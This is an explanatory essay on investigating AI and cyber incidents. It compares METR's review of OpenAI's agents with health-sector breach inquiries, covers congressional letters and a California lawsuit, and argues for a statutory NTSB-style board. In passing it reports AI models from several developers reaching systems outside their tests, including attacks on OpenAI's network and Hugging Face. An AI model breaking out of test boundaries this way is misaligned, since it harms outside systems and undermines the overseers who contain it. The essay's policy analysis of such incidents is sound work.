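The table sets the terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI beside those of the health reviews.

| Incident | Reviewer | Who chose the reviewer | Access | What stayed out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2021 | PwC | The HSE's board and chief executive | More than 190 people and 2,500 documents | Some technical details; hospitals' names |
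| SingHealth, 2018 | Committee of Inquiry | The government | Witnesses it could summon | The full report, which the government classified |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | None published | Nobody | Senators questioned the chief executive | Nearly everything inside the company |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | METR, with a Redwood researcher | OpenAI | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts | Non-public information that OpenAI removed; the events of 19 July, which were out of scope |

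The limits OpenAI set on the scope of METR's review probably matter more than any redactions. Readers can follow the HSE attack almost hour by hour in PwC's public report, despite its cuts, but METR could not examine the attack on OpenAI's own network, which is the part most relevant to protecting weights.

OpenAI published its own long technical report on 26 August, and Anthropic promised to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents in its hacking tests. Both companies may be this open partly because they ask the public to trust them with dangerous technology.

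### Letters and lawsuits

Greg Casar, the member of Congress who had written to Anthropic in August about those incidents, wrote again on 2 September because he found the reply inadequate. He said the company had withheld the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, whether they had kept records of it, and whose job it was to read them. PwC asked the HSE much the same questions. Casar also wanted METR's full findings, with a date, and the company's rules on when staff must tell senior managers about an incident.

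Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. He replied, reasonably, that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim without the logs. But one member of Congress can only request an answer, and there was no penalty for missing the 15 September deadline he set. A committee with subpoena power could have compelled an answer.

Courts can also provide a check. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, including about events that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. The allegation is unproven, and the case could end in a settlement that reveals little.

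The suit may also make companies more guarded. It came less than three months after OpenAI published its technical report, and lawyers at other developers will have noticed the timing. Lawyers for ransomware victims already discourage written reports for fear of lawsuits. A state can't reasonably promise never to sue a company that admits a failure, but companies will disclose less if honest disclosure mainly gives evidence to those suing them.

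### The case for a standing board

Aviation deals with this conflict by separating investigation from decisions about liability. The NTSB, the American air-accident investigator, does not assign legal liability, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The transportation secretary must respond formally to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, and the board keeps a public record of which ones recipients have carried out. No equivalent body does this for cyberattacks on hospitals or AI developers.

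The US government tried to create something similar for cybersecurity. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. It completed three reviews. The last, published in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

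Two details of that review are relevant to AI developers. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, but it didn't know how they had, and it corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board couldn't order anything, but its report still had consequences. Within weeks Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and its president later accepted responsibility before Congress for every failing the report described.

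The board's record also supports the sceptics. It had no power to demand evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it reviewed a software flaw called Log4j instead. Members from industry had to stand aside when a competitor was under review. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and that review was never published.

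For AI, the expertise problem would be worse. Few people understand both frontier models and the methods of intelligence agencies, and most of them work for the developers, their outside assessors or governments. Much of the evidence about a theft by a state would be secret, and a detailed public report could help the next thief. A small field also has few incidents, so a permanent staff might have little to do in some years.

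The last objection has weakened since July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute have all reported models reaching systems outside their tests, and a board examining these incidents together could have found the shared fault sooner than four organisations working separately. Secrecy is manageable, as in Singapore, where the committee gave the government a classified report and the public a detailed one. The hardest objection to answer is that a board would lack expertise, and it might have to borrow staff from METR or the agencies that test models.

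The January 2025 dismissals from the Cyber Safety Review Board bear more on how to set up such a board than on whether to have one. An executive order created the board, so the next administration could dismiss all its members in a day. Congress created the NTSB by statute, which is a stronger foundation. The ten-person board that Trump is considering would have the same weakness as the Cyber Safety Review Board unless Congress acts.
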